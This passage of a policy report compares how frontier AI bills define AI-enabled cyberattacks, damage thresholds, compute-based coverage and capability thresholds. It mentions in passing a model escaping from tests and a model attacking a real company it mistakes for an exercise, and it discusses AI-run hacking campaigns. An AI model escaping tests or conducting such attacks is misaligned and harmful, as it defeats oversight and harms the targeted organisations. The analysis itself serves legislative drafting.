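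The texts differ most clearly on the hospital case. People planned and launched the attack, so SB 53 and S8828 don't apply, however much the code contributed. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had only a weak argument that the code was not "precise instructions" for conducting an attack, because code is a set of exact instructions and this code carried out the central step. The FRONTIER Act applies if the code is a cyber weapon and the help wasn't publicly available.

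All the published texts exclude the manual, which is the right result. If the model had also worked out which settings in the manual would damage the pumps at a particular plant, the information exclusion would no longer apply. SB 53 and S8828 still wouldn't cover the attack, because a person directed it.

### Drafting options

Copying SB 53's clause is the cautious choice. The clause avoids treating everyday programming help as dangerous, and it covers models that escape from tests. But it misses the attacks most often mentioned in speeches about AI and infrastructure, in which a state or a gang uses a model as a tool.

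Replacing "no meaningful" with SB 1047's "limited" would cover GTG-1002 and similar campaigns. The drafter would then have to define "limited", because a person can do 10 percent of the work and still make all the important decisions. Even a good definition would not cover the hospital case, where the model wrote the code and people did the rest.

Restoring the phrase "assist in a cyberattack" would cover all three harmful cases, but it would also cover far too much else. Explaining how passwords work or fixing an error in a program whose purpose is unknown to the model can assist an attack. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by covering only weapons, but it therefore misses attackers who log in with stolen credentials and use standard tools.

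A drafter could instead name the attackers or targets of greatest concern. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure as "adverse AI incidents", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such wording plainly covers state hackers, so no one has to argue about oversight. But a developer often can't tell whether a user works for a foreign government, and a domestic gang that attacks ordinary companies would fall outside both categories.

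The best option is to write separate clauses for what a model does and for the help it gives, and to define the central term:

- "Cyberattack" means accessing, disrupting, damaging or taking control of a computer system or its data without authorization.
- The law covers a frontier model that carries out a substantial part of a cyberattack, whether or not a person directs it.
- It also covers a frontier model that makes a cyberattack on critical infrastructure substantially easier for a person than it would be without any foundation model.

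Under these clauses, GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face break-in fall under the second item, the hospital attack falls under the third, and the public manual is not covered. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it includes a model that mistakes a real company for an exercise. It excludes a security firm testing a client's network with permission, because it applies only to unauthorized conduct.

The third item would still cover some work that defenders need, such as finding flaws in pump controllers in order to repair them. This does little harm if the law only requires the developer to assess that ability and explain how it manages the risk, but a drafter should tie any power to block a release to a narrower clause. Because the third item is limited to critical infrastructure, it also leaves out help with attacks on ordinary companies. A sponsor whose main concern is the total cost of cybercrime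 would have to remove that limit, and much more ordinary programming help would then need assessment.

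## Setting the damage threshold

An attack that meets every condition on conduct and causation still falls outside the US texts if it could not do enough harm. The texts set the minimum harm in casualties or dollars, and their wording determines which losses count toward it and whether losses from several attacks can be combined.

### Where the numbers came from

The table follows the figures through each version. The SB 1047 rows describe its clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

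| Text | Casualties | Damage | Attacks counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | None | At least $500 million | "Multiple related incidents" |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | "Multiple related incidents" |
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, adjusted yearly for inflation | A "series of cyberattacks" |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A "scheme, or course of conduct" |
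| SB 53, September 2025; S8828; FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None, because the harm must come from a "single incident" |

The $500 million figure was already in SB 1047 when the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill in April 2024. That committee's summary of the bill doesn't explain the figure, and neither does the summary that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared in June. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also gives the number without explaining it.

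The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) did not define "mass casualties". A federal statute defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident, so a court could have settled on a number far below 50.

SB 53 doubled the dollar figure and specified a number of casualties, which was 100 in the July 2025 text that the Assembly committee analysed. New York's legislature had passed the original RAISE Act a month earlier with the same two figures and nearly the same description of the damage, so the two bills probably drew on a common template.

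By September the number in SB 53 had been lowered to 50. The Assembly committee's staff listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns", and this was not among them. Opponents are unlikely to have asked for it, because a lower number makes the law broader. CalMatters, citing Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. The new number may have come from that office, but that is a guess.

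Staff also described the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", although the definition counts serious injuries too. A sponsor who repeated that description would make the law sound much narrower than it is.

New York's S8828 and the FRONTIER Act use SB 53's final figures. A sponsor who also copies them will need an independent defense, and the simplest is to name the past attacks that the law should cover.

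Inflation also lowers the real value of the harm figures. The FRONTIER Act lets the new federal official raise the coverage thresholds, partly to reflect inflation, but its rulemaking section does not let the official raise the harm figures. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's dollars, so the law would gradually cover smaller attacks. SB 1047's yearly adjustment would have prevented this.

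### What counts as damage

SB 1047 set its threshold at $500 million "of damage", which could be of any kind. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted "damage to rights in money or property", and the final version counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". New York and the FRONTIER Act use the final wording. This change in wording may narrow the law more than doubling the dollar figure did.

S8828 in the New York State Senate and the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives both define property to include intangible property, such as data, software, trade secrets and the money in a bank account. Both exclude a fall in the value of shares, which makes sense because a 0.1 percent drop in share price takes $1 billion off the market value of a company worth $1 trillion. But the FRONTIER Act puts this exclusion inside its definition of property, and a loss of value isn't a kind of property.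 S8828 is clearer because a separate section provides that lost equity value does not count as damage to or loss of property.

A ransom should count, since the victim loses the money. The cost of repairing computers or restoring wiped data should count too, because repair cost is an ordinary measure of property damage. Fees for lawyers and investigators, and the cost of monitoring customers' credit after a data theft, are less certain.

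Lost output is the hardest category and often the largest. A company doesn't own the profit it would have made next week, so on a narrow reading it loses no property when its factory sits idle. The standard liability insurance policy for American businesses includes "loss of use" in its definition of property damage, which suggests that drafters who want to cover it say so. California's legislature also removed the phrase "rights in money", which would have made lost income more likely to count.

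A regulator could answer that courts often award compensation for loss of use when someone damages property, and that California law treats a business's goodwill as property. The narrow reading is more natural, but the wording is unclear enough that a developer and a regulator could disagree about more than $1 billion of the same loss.

Delayed medical care counts only if it leads to death or serious injury, and neither S8828 nor the FRONTIER Act defines a serious injury. Three health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is the total for all the attacks they studied, so a single attack would have to be far worse than most to pass 50 deaths. Serious injuries could bring an attack closer to the threshold, but the study did not count them.

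Such deaths are also easier to predict than to prove. Suppose an outage disrupts care for 20,000 patients and raises each one's chance of death or serious injury by 0.3 percentage points. An assessment made in advance can use the expected toll of 60 people. After the outage, it may be impossible to identify which patients it harmed.

### Four attacks made without AI

None of the four attacks in the next table has been shown to have involved a frontier model, so they are useful only for testing the wording on harm. None is documented to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

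| Attack | Estimated loss | What the loss consists of | More than $1 billion in property? | More than $1 billion if lost output counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Wiped computers, rebuilding, lost sales and production | Probably | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Tens of millions for the company; no accepted total | Ransom of $4.4 million, restoring systems | No | Probably not |
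| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion for its parent company | Response costs, lost business, ransom of $22 million | Unclear | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Mostly lost production at the carmaker and its suppliers | Probably not | Yes |

NotPetya was destructive malware that Russian military intelligence spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The $10 billion figure is a White House estimate without a published breakdown. The attack would meet the threshold under the narrow reading if damaged or destroyed property made up just over a tenth of that sum. This is plausible because the malware wiped computers at companies around the world. The drug maker Merck alone claimed losses of $1.4 billion in a dispute with its insurers, though its claim included disrupted production.

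The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that a famous attack can fall far short of the damage threshold. The company's chief executive expected restoring its systems to cost tens of millions of dollars. The pipeline normally carried about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, so a five-day shutdown held back roughly 500 million gallons, worth about $1 billion at $2 a gallon. But most of that fuel was late rather than lost. A statute that counted the full value of delayed goods would exaggerate the harm of many short outages.

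UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, described most of its $3.1 billion total as the cost of responding to the attack. That included rebuilding its claims system, which resembles repairing property. It also included higher medical bills, because the company had suspended some of its usual checks on treatment. Those bills are much harder to describe as property damage. The total leaves out losses at hospitals and pharmacies, although many hospitals and pharmacies eventually received the payments that the attack had delayed.

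The best estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack is £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, from Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that rates the financial impact of cyber incidents. Production stopped for about five weeks. The carmaker's accounts for the quarter listed £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack. Even if all of that were property damage, it would be about a quarter of the threshold.

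None of these estimates falls between $500 million and $1 billion, so choosing SB 1047's figure over SB 53's would probably not change which attacks meet the threshold. Counting lost output puts the Jaguar Land Rover attack over the threshold and removes the doubt about whether Change Healthcare meets it. A sponsor who wants the law to cover attacks like these should focus more on how it defines loss than on the dollar figure.

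### A blackout with little damage

Suppose an attack on a regional grid operator hurts nobody but causes $120 million in equipment damage and spoiled goods, and costs factories and shops $1.4 billion in lost output. On the narrow reading, only the $120 million counts, which is 12 percent of the $1 billion threshold. If all the lost output counts too, the total is $1.52 billion and the attack qualifies.

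A middle reading would count only losses from being unable to use damaged equipment. These would include the grid operator's lost sales while its equipment was broken. But the factories' machines still work and only lack power, so most of the $1.4 billion would still not count. A developer that took either of these readings could omit a regional blackout from its safety framework, even though blackouts are among the harms that sponsors most often mention.

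A drafter can fix this by defining damage to include repair and recovery costs, money paid to the attacker, and output lost because of the incident. The definition should count only output that nobody makes up later, since a factory can often work extra shifts once the power returns. It should also avoid counting the same output twice, as when a supplier's unsold part is counted both on its own and in the price of a car that was never built.

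For infrastructure, the definition of damage should include lost output, because losing the service is the main harm. The objection is that this makes $1 billion easy to reach. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, so a day-long blackout of a large metropolitan area with 1.3 percent of national output would be enough. Most legislators would probably want the law to cover such a blackout.

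### One incident or many

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into 400 companies, and each intrusion costs the victim $5 million. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the loss from each intrusion is only 0.5 percent of the threshold. If every intrusion counts as a separate incident, the final version of SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act all exclude the whole campaign.

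Four hundred intrusions is a realistic number. CrowdStrike saw a Chinese group breach about 140 targets in 11 days, and at that pace 400 would take about a month. The $5 million cost, however, is invented.

Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the campaign would probably have qualified as a "scheme, or course of conduct". SB 1047's "series of cyberattacks" would have covered it only if the victims were critical infrastructure. That bill also had a catch-all for other harms "of comparable severity", but reading it to cover any set of thefts costing $500 million would make the bill's more specific clauses almost redundant.

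None of the later texts defines a "single incident". NotPetya could reasonably count as one, because its makers released one piece of malware through one supplier. The 400 intrusions might also count as one if the attacker reached every victim through the same contractor, but they look more like 400 incidents if the attacker found a separate way into each company.

Insurers have fought over similar wording. After September 11, juries had to decide whether the destruction of the World Trade Center was one "occurrence" or two, with several billion dollars at stake. Everyone agreed on what had happened, but the juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policy terms differed.

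Adding up the losses from every attack that involved a model would make the threshold too easy to reach. Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2024. A model that materially contributed to 7 percent of such losses would pass $1 billion, and any popular model might do that by helping many petty fraudsters write emails.

A workable compromise is to count attacks together if, within 12 months, the same person or group carries them out or they pass through the same compromised supplier. The 400 intrusions would then qualify. If 40 unrelated gangs had each carried out ten of them, each gang's total would be $50 million and none would qualify. A sponsor who mainly wants to prevent one very large disaster may reasonably keep the "single incident" wording.

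### Definitions that need no dollar figure

Two proposed amendments in Congress describe the harm by what happens to the infrastructure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Bob Latta of Ohio offered in June, defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The definition includes AI's potential to disrupt critical infrastructure or cause "loss of operational control" over it, if the disruption or loss is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A Senate amendment by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) in July, uses the same wording on infrastructure.

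This definition covers the blackout without requiring anyone to decide whether lost output is property. It can also apply before service stops, because an attacker who takes over the controls has already caused a loss of operational control. The 400 intrusions qualify only if they disrupt infrastructure seriously enough, so a campaign of thefts from ordinary companies would probably still fall outside the definition.

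The weakness is that neither amendment defines "significant impact". The July 2026 lockouts at small water systems clearly caused a loss of operational control, but it is a matter of opinion whether 90 minutes without a treatment plant in one Minnesota town has a significant impact on public health. The amendments also don't define critical infrastructure, and the federal definition is broad.

Vague wording does less harm in these amendments than it would in a law on developers' duties. Both amendments would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information about AI security risks, or when they notify the government and then agree to delay a model. A company that is unsure whether it qualifies can choose not to rely on the exemption, but a developer that faces a penalty for failing to assess a "significant" risk can't opt out of that duty.

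The EU AI Act also sets no monetary threshold for damage. Before any incident, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread widely. Afterwards, they must report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious harm to property, and "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

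The word "irreversible" makes the infrastructure test hard to meet. Colonial Pipeline restarted after five days, and the Ukrainian power companies restored supply within hours, so a lawyer could argue that neither disruption was irreversible. That argument would be weaker if an attack destroyed large transformers, though even those can be replaced. A drafter who borrows the European wording should write "serious or irreversible" or just "serious".

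Numerical thresholds can make a functional definition more certain without assigning a dollar value to the damage. American electric utilities already have to report to the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. A frontier AI bill could set a higher threshold, such as 100,000 people losing power, water or emergency care for 24 hours. The blackout example would meet that threshold if it lasted a day, but the Minnesota lockout would not. Banks and payment systems would need a separate measure, because their outages affect transactions more than households.

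A dollar threshold still has two advantages. It covers harm to companies outside critical infrastructure, such as a carmaker, and it makes clear to small developers and courts that the law concerns only extreme losses. A duty to assess risk should apply if the attack would meet either test. A power to block a model should keep the high dollar threshold and require strong evidence that the model could cause harm on that scale, because a mistake could cost the developer a great deal.

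### Estimating a loss that hasn't happened

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that $1 billion in harm will occur, so the threshold can apply even though no AI-enabled attack is known to have cost that much. A developer has to estimate this risk before any attack, as an engineer assesses whether a dam could fail. An intrusion that costs one hospital $10 million can be good evidence of a catastrophic risk if the same method would work on a thousand hospitals through a shared supplier.

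A dollar threshold is less certain than it looks because the damage must be estimated in advance. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly losses ranged from below $1 billion to above it, and the chance of a single billion-dollar attack is even harder to estimate. A regulator should therefore ask the developer for the probability of exceeding the threshold and the assumptions behind it, as well as the expected loss.

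Actual losses matter for one reporting duty. In SB 53, S8828 and the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The natural reading is that the large loss must already have occurred, but it may take months to learn how large a loss is. In April 2024 UnitedHealth expected the Change Healthcare attack to cost it up to $1.6 billion that year, and by the following January the total was almost twice as high. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. That would usually be long enough to count the customers without service, but almost never long enough to get a reliable loss figure.

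The threshold also affects how licensed verifiers would apply the FRONTIER Act. They must judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would therefore weigh all of the benefits against only those harms that could pass the threshold. If a model was likely to enable the $2 billion campaign of 400 intrusions, and each intrusion was a separate incident, verifiers would count none of that loss against the model. The drafters could correct this by telling verifiers to weigh all serious harm from cyberattacks, while keeping the $1 billion figure to decide which risks require an assessment.

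## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Only developers covered by the law have to assess the chance of a billion-dollar attack. The US texts mostly use training compute to determine which models are covered, then revenue or spending to determine which companies have the heavier duties.

### The tests in the texts

SB 53, New York's S8828 and the federal FRONTIER Act all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes by the developer. One copy of the FRONTIER Act prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260. A court would probably see the mistake, but a sponsor who borrows the clause should write the number out in full.

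The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives then sorts these developers by their finances over the preceding 36 months. The calculation includes affiliates and is repeated on the first day of each month.

- A large frontier developer had gross revenues of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had gross revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

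A developer must meet both thresholds to enter a tier. Every frontier developer must publish reports on its new models and report incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits, and very large ones must hire a licensed verifier.

SB 53 has one financial test, annual revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. At a steady pace, that is $1.5 billion over 36 months, 30 times the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue figure. Spending will therefore usually decide who counts as large under the federal bill. For example, a software company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI in three years is a large developer in California but not under the federal bill.

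The June discussion draft was closer to California's approach. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, it set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It also excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less from the definition of frontier developer. The July bill dropped that exclusion, so even a company with no revenue now has the basic duties.

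Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the bill's coverage tests measures a system's ability, so Saxena (2026) was wrong to write in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would set obligations "according to what a system can do".

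The requirement to meet both figures leaves a gap. A laboratory that spent $4.5 billion in three years without selling anything would not be a large developer under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, yet its model weights would be just as useful to a thief as those of a company with customers. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a choice of two financial tests. A company above the compute threshold would be covered if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or if its annual AI research and development costs exceeded $1 billion. Replacing "and" with "or" closes the gap without affecting small companies.

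The EU AI Act also has a compute threshold, set at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The table applies the four approaches to hypothetical developers that all offer their models in both California and the EU.

| Invented developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
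| Laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $1.5 billion a year in AI spending | Basic duties | Basic duties | Presumed systemic risk | Covered |
| Consumer company: 2 × 10^26 operations, $700 million a year in AI revenue, $1.4 billion a year in AI spending | Large developer | Large developer | Presumed systemic risk | Covered |
| Open-weight start-up: 4 × 10^25 operations, $15 million a year in revenue, $100 million a year in AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |

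### What a compute test assumes about attackers

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that dangerous hacking ability appears first, and mainly, in the largest training runs. If so, an attacker who wants serious help has to use a model the law covers. In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature describes the law as aimed at "the very most advanced" systems, but acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

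The evidence supports "first", since models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-funded developers, were the first to complete AISI's simulated networks. "Chiefly" is harder to defend, because downloadable models have trailed the leading models by only months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes it a condition of any training threshold that models below it "remain non-dangerous".

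More efficient training weakens that condition. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for it each year. After two years, a developer can reproduce the ability with 10^26 operations, and the US texts would not cover the new model because they apply only to models that used more than that.

Strong models have already been trained with far less computation than the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. V3 competed with leading products of its day, but this calculation doesn't measure its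 hacking ability or cover DeepSeek's later models.

An attacker can also use more computing power while running a model, which is known as inference. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's range when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference computing.

Adding inference to the training total would not fix this. A model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens. That is one five-millionth of 10^26, so an attacker can get much better results from a model with too little extra computing to change the total noticeably.

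Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a second model with 2 × 10^25. Under the most natural reading of the US texts, only the second model's own training counts, so it is not a frontier model and the company can leave it out of its safety framework. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's, according to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Restoring the original wording would close the gap for domestic developers, although a foreign company could still train on an American model's outputs.

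Specialist hacking tools can fall outside both SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act. Under both, a foundation model must have broad training data and general output, so a model trained only for hacking doesn't qualify, however large it is. More often, a toolmaker fine-tunes a model that somebody else released. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which excludes a toolmaker that did only the last small part of the training. The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks those words, so a regulator might argue that the original developer's computing power counts as well. Neither covers a program such as ARTEX, which contains no model.

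*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests using several thresholds, one for general ability and others for specific areas of risk. Meeting any one of them would be enough to bring a model or developer under the law. A cyber threshold would cover a dangerous specialist model, but it could also cover products that security companies use to test their clients' networks, so it would need an exemption for controlled defensive use.

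Lowering the compute figure would do less about foreign open-weight developers. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it could cover a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. Collecting a penalty from a company without American assets would be harder, and a company that gives its model away may have too little revenue to count as a large developer. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, so for those attackers the assumption behind the compute test already fails.

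### Why legislators still use compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company can estimate its training compute before training starts. There are established methods for measuring compute, and a data center operator may be able to verify the figure. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to look for the same qualities in any new definition, which should be simple, possible to apply before training, and verifiable by outsiders.

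A test of ability lacks these advantages at the start. If the law covers only models that can hack well, somebody has to test every model to find out which ones it covers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. It recommends using compute as the trigger and adjusting the threshold over time based on test results.

A high compute threshold also spares small companies. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. No small company would reach that threshold by accident. If computing became four times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $35 million, so the separate spending test in the FRONTIER Act is useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)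 argues that the burden is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps: some think thresholds can work if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The California working group took the third view and advised against using compute alone. That view is the most convincing for cyberattacks, because compute is a good way to decide which companies a regulator should question first, but a model below the threshold may still be dangerous.

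### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending figures, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

The bill's own criteria conflict with this limit. They require the official to choose the figures that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If developers could build a dangerous model with less computing, the official would have reason to lower the compute figure but no power to do so.

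There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold above 10^26 operations. Maldonado writes that no model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models may be harmless, but the burden of regulating them is smaller than their number suggests, because one company can train many of them and the most demanding duties apply only to companies that also meet the financial tests.

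A rule that only allows increases in the threshold also stops an agency from extending its own reach, and it gives companies below the threshold some certainty. But any reduction has to go through Congress. In September, Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called getting his AI package through the House "a frustratingly slow process," Saxena reports.

At AISI's two doubling times, the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete would grow 8-fold or about 34-fold in the two years between reviews. The last row of the table adds roughly six months for the 180-day delay, which would matter for safety if Congress allowed reductions under the same schedule.

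| Time since the last review | Growth if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |
| 30 months | 13 times | 83 times |

If models could do a 16-minute task at one review, they could do a task of about two hours at the next one on the slower trend, or about nine hours on the faster one. A two-yearly review can therefore be well out of date before the next one. The table can't be used to set the compute figure, for example by dividing 10^26 by 34, because a model that can do tasks 34 times as long doesn't necessarily take 34 times as much computing to train.

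Other texts allow changes in either direction but differ in who makes them:

- Under SB 53, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are only advice, and the legislature has to change the definitions itself.
- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update explains.
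- The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.
- Anthropic's proposal has a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

The European rule is the best template for a field that changes this quickly, because the Commission can act without a new law and elected bodies keep a veto. An American version could require a public comment period, and longer notice for lowering the threshold than for raising it, since lowering it brings in companies that had no reason to prepare. It could also require an immediate review if a model below the threshold shows dangerous cyber ability.

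Drafters of the SAFE AI Act could still adopt such a rule. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, quotes her as saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" but doesn't explain how. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

### Choosing models by what they can do

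The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria include test results and the number of users. A developer whose model used more than 10^25 operations can try to rebut the presumption by showing, in Maldonado's words, that the model's capabilities are "inferior to those of the most advanced models". The American texts offer neither route, so they exclude small models that hack well and cover large ones that can't hack at all.

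Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would use a model's performance, rather than compute, to decide whether it is covered. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at NIST would develop the tests and periodically reassess them. Covered developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release.

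This definition would cover cheaply trained and distilled models. It also applies to systems that combine several models, so an attacker's assistant built from small models could qualify. But "could be modified" is very broad, because a skilled team can teach a general-purpose model many new tasks. A small developer might not know that the law applied to it until it had run the board's tests. The fine for failing to give access starts at $100,000 a day, though the bill allows seven days to comply before the government can sue.

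Maldonado would have Congress direct CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She also wants the category to stay small and move with the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* limits its definition to systems no more than a year behind the best. A definition tied to the frontier suits a law about general progress in AI but works poorly for hacking, because a model that can take over a small utility's network doesn't lose that ability when a rival releases a better one. It becomes less dangerous only if the utility repairs its defenses, so a cyber threshold should depend on what a model can do to typical targets rather than on its rank among other models.

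A combined test would avoid most of these problems. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would be covered automatically, as they are now. Those that use between 10^25 and 10^26 would run a short set of standard cyber tests before release and send the regulator the results. They would take on the full duties only if the results showed that the model was dangerous. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for hacking would run the same tests if it offered the modified model to others. The regulator could also designate a model trained with less computing, but it would have to designate an open-weight model before release, because the developer can't recall copies afterward.

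## Setting the tests, reports and emergency powers

Before a law can use test results to determine which developers take on the full duties, someone must decide which results are bad enough. This is usually done with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards apply. Reporting duties and emergency powers have their own triggers, and each trigger works better against some attackers than others.

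### The thresholds developers use now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, had two levels of cyber capability. A model counted as High if it removed a bottleneck that keeps hacking operations small. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding useful flaws and writing code to exploit them. A model counted as Critical if it could build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

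The High level fits a criminal group that already knows how to hack and wants more victims. At the Critical level, the attacker only has to choose a goal. Both levels measure ability, so a regulator can't learn from them whether the model would attack without being asked.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber level. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches it by giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The February 2025 version required the model to cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more. A model that cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $200,000 would have stayed below that threshold, however many new attackers could then afford it. The September version covers the harm from those attackers, but someone has to estimate how many there are and how much damage they would do.

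OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical cyber model on September 1, 2026. Irregular had found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, so OpenAI could have avoided the label by arguing about the word "hardened", but it chose the cautious reading. Within days it began releasing Astra, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group. A developer that sets its own threshold also decides what happens when a model crosses it, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model but doesn't forbid a release.

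### Who should set them

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their own thresholds. Developers must explain in their frameworks which thresholds they use and how they test for them, but they could lawfully adopt OpenAI's wording, Google's or something weaker.

The federal bill would add a check by requiring the new Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, about six months before the first frameworks are due. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, these rules must address every required part of a framework, including the thresholds, but it is unclear whether they could set a threshold at a particular level. An official might read the clause as allowing this, but a developer would point out that the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

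For very large developers, the licensed verifiers would come closer to setting a standard. A license applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. A verifier loses its license if technology makes its methods obsolete. But the developer picks its verifier, and different verifiers may use different tests, so two equally capable models could get different verdicts.

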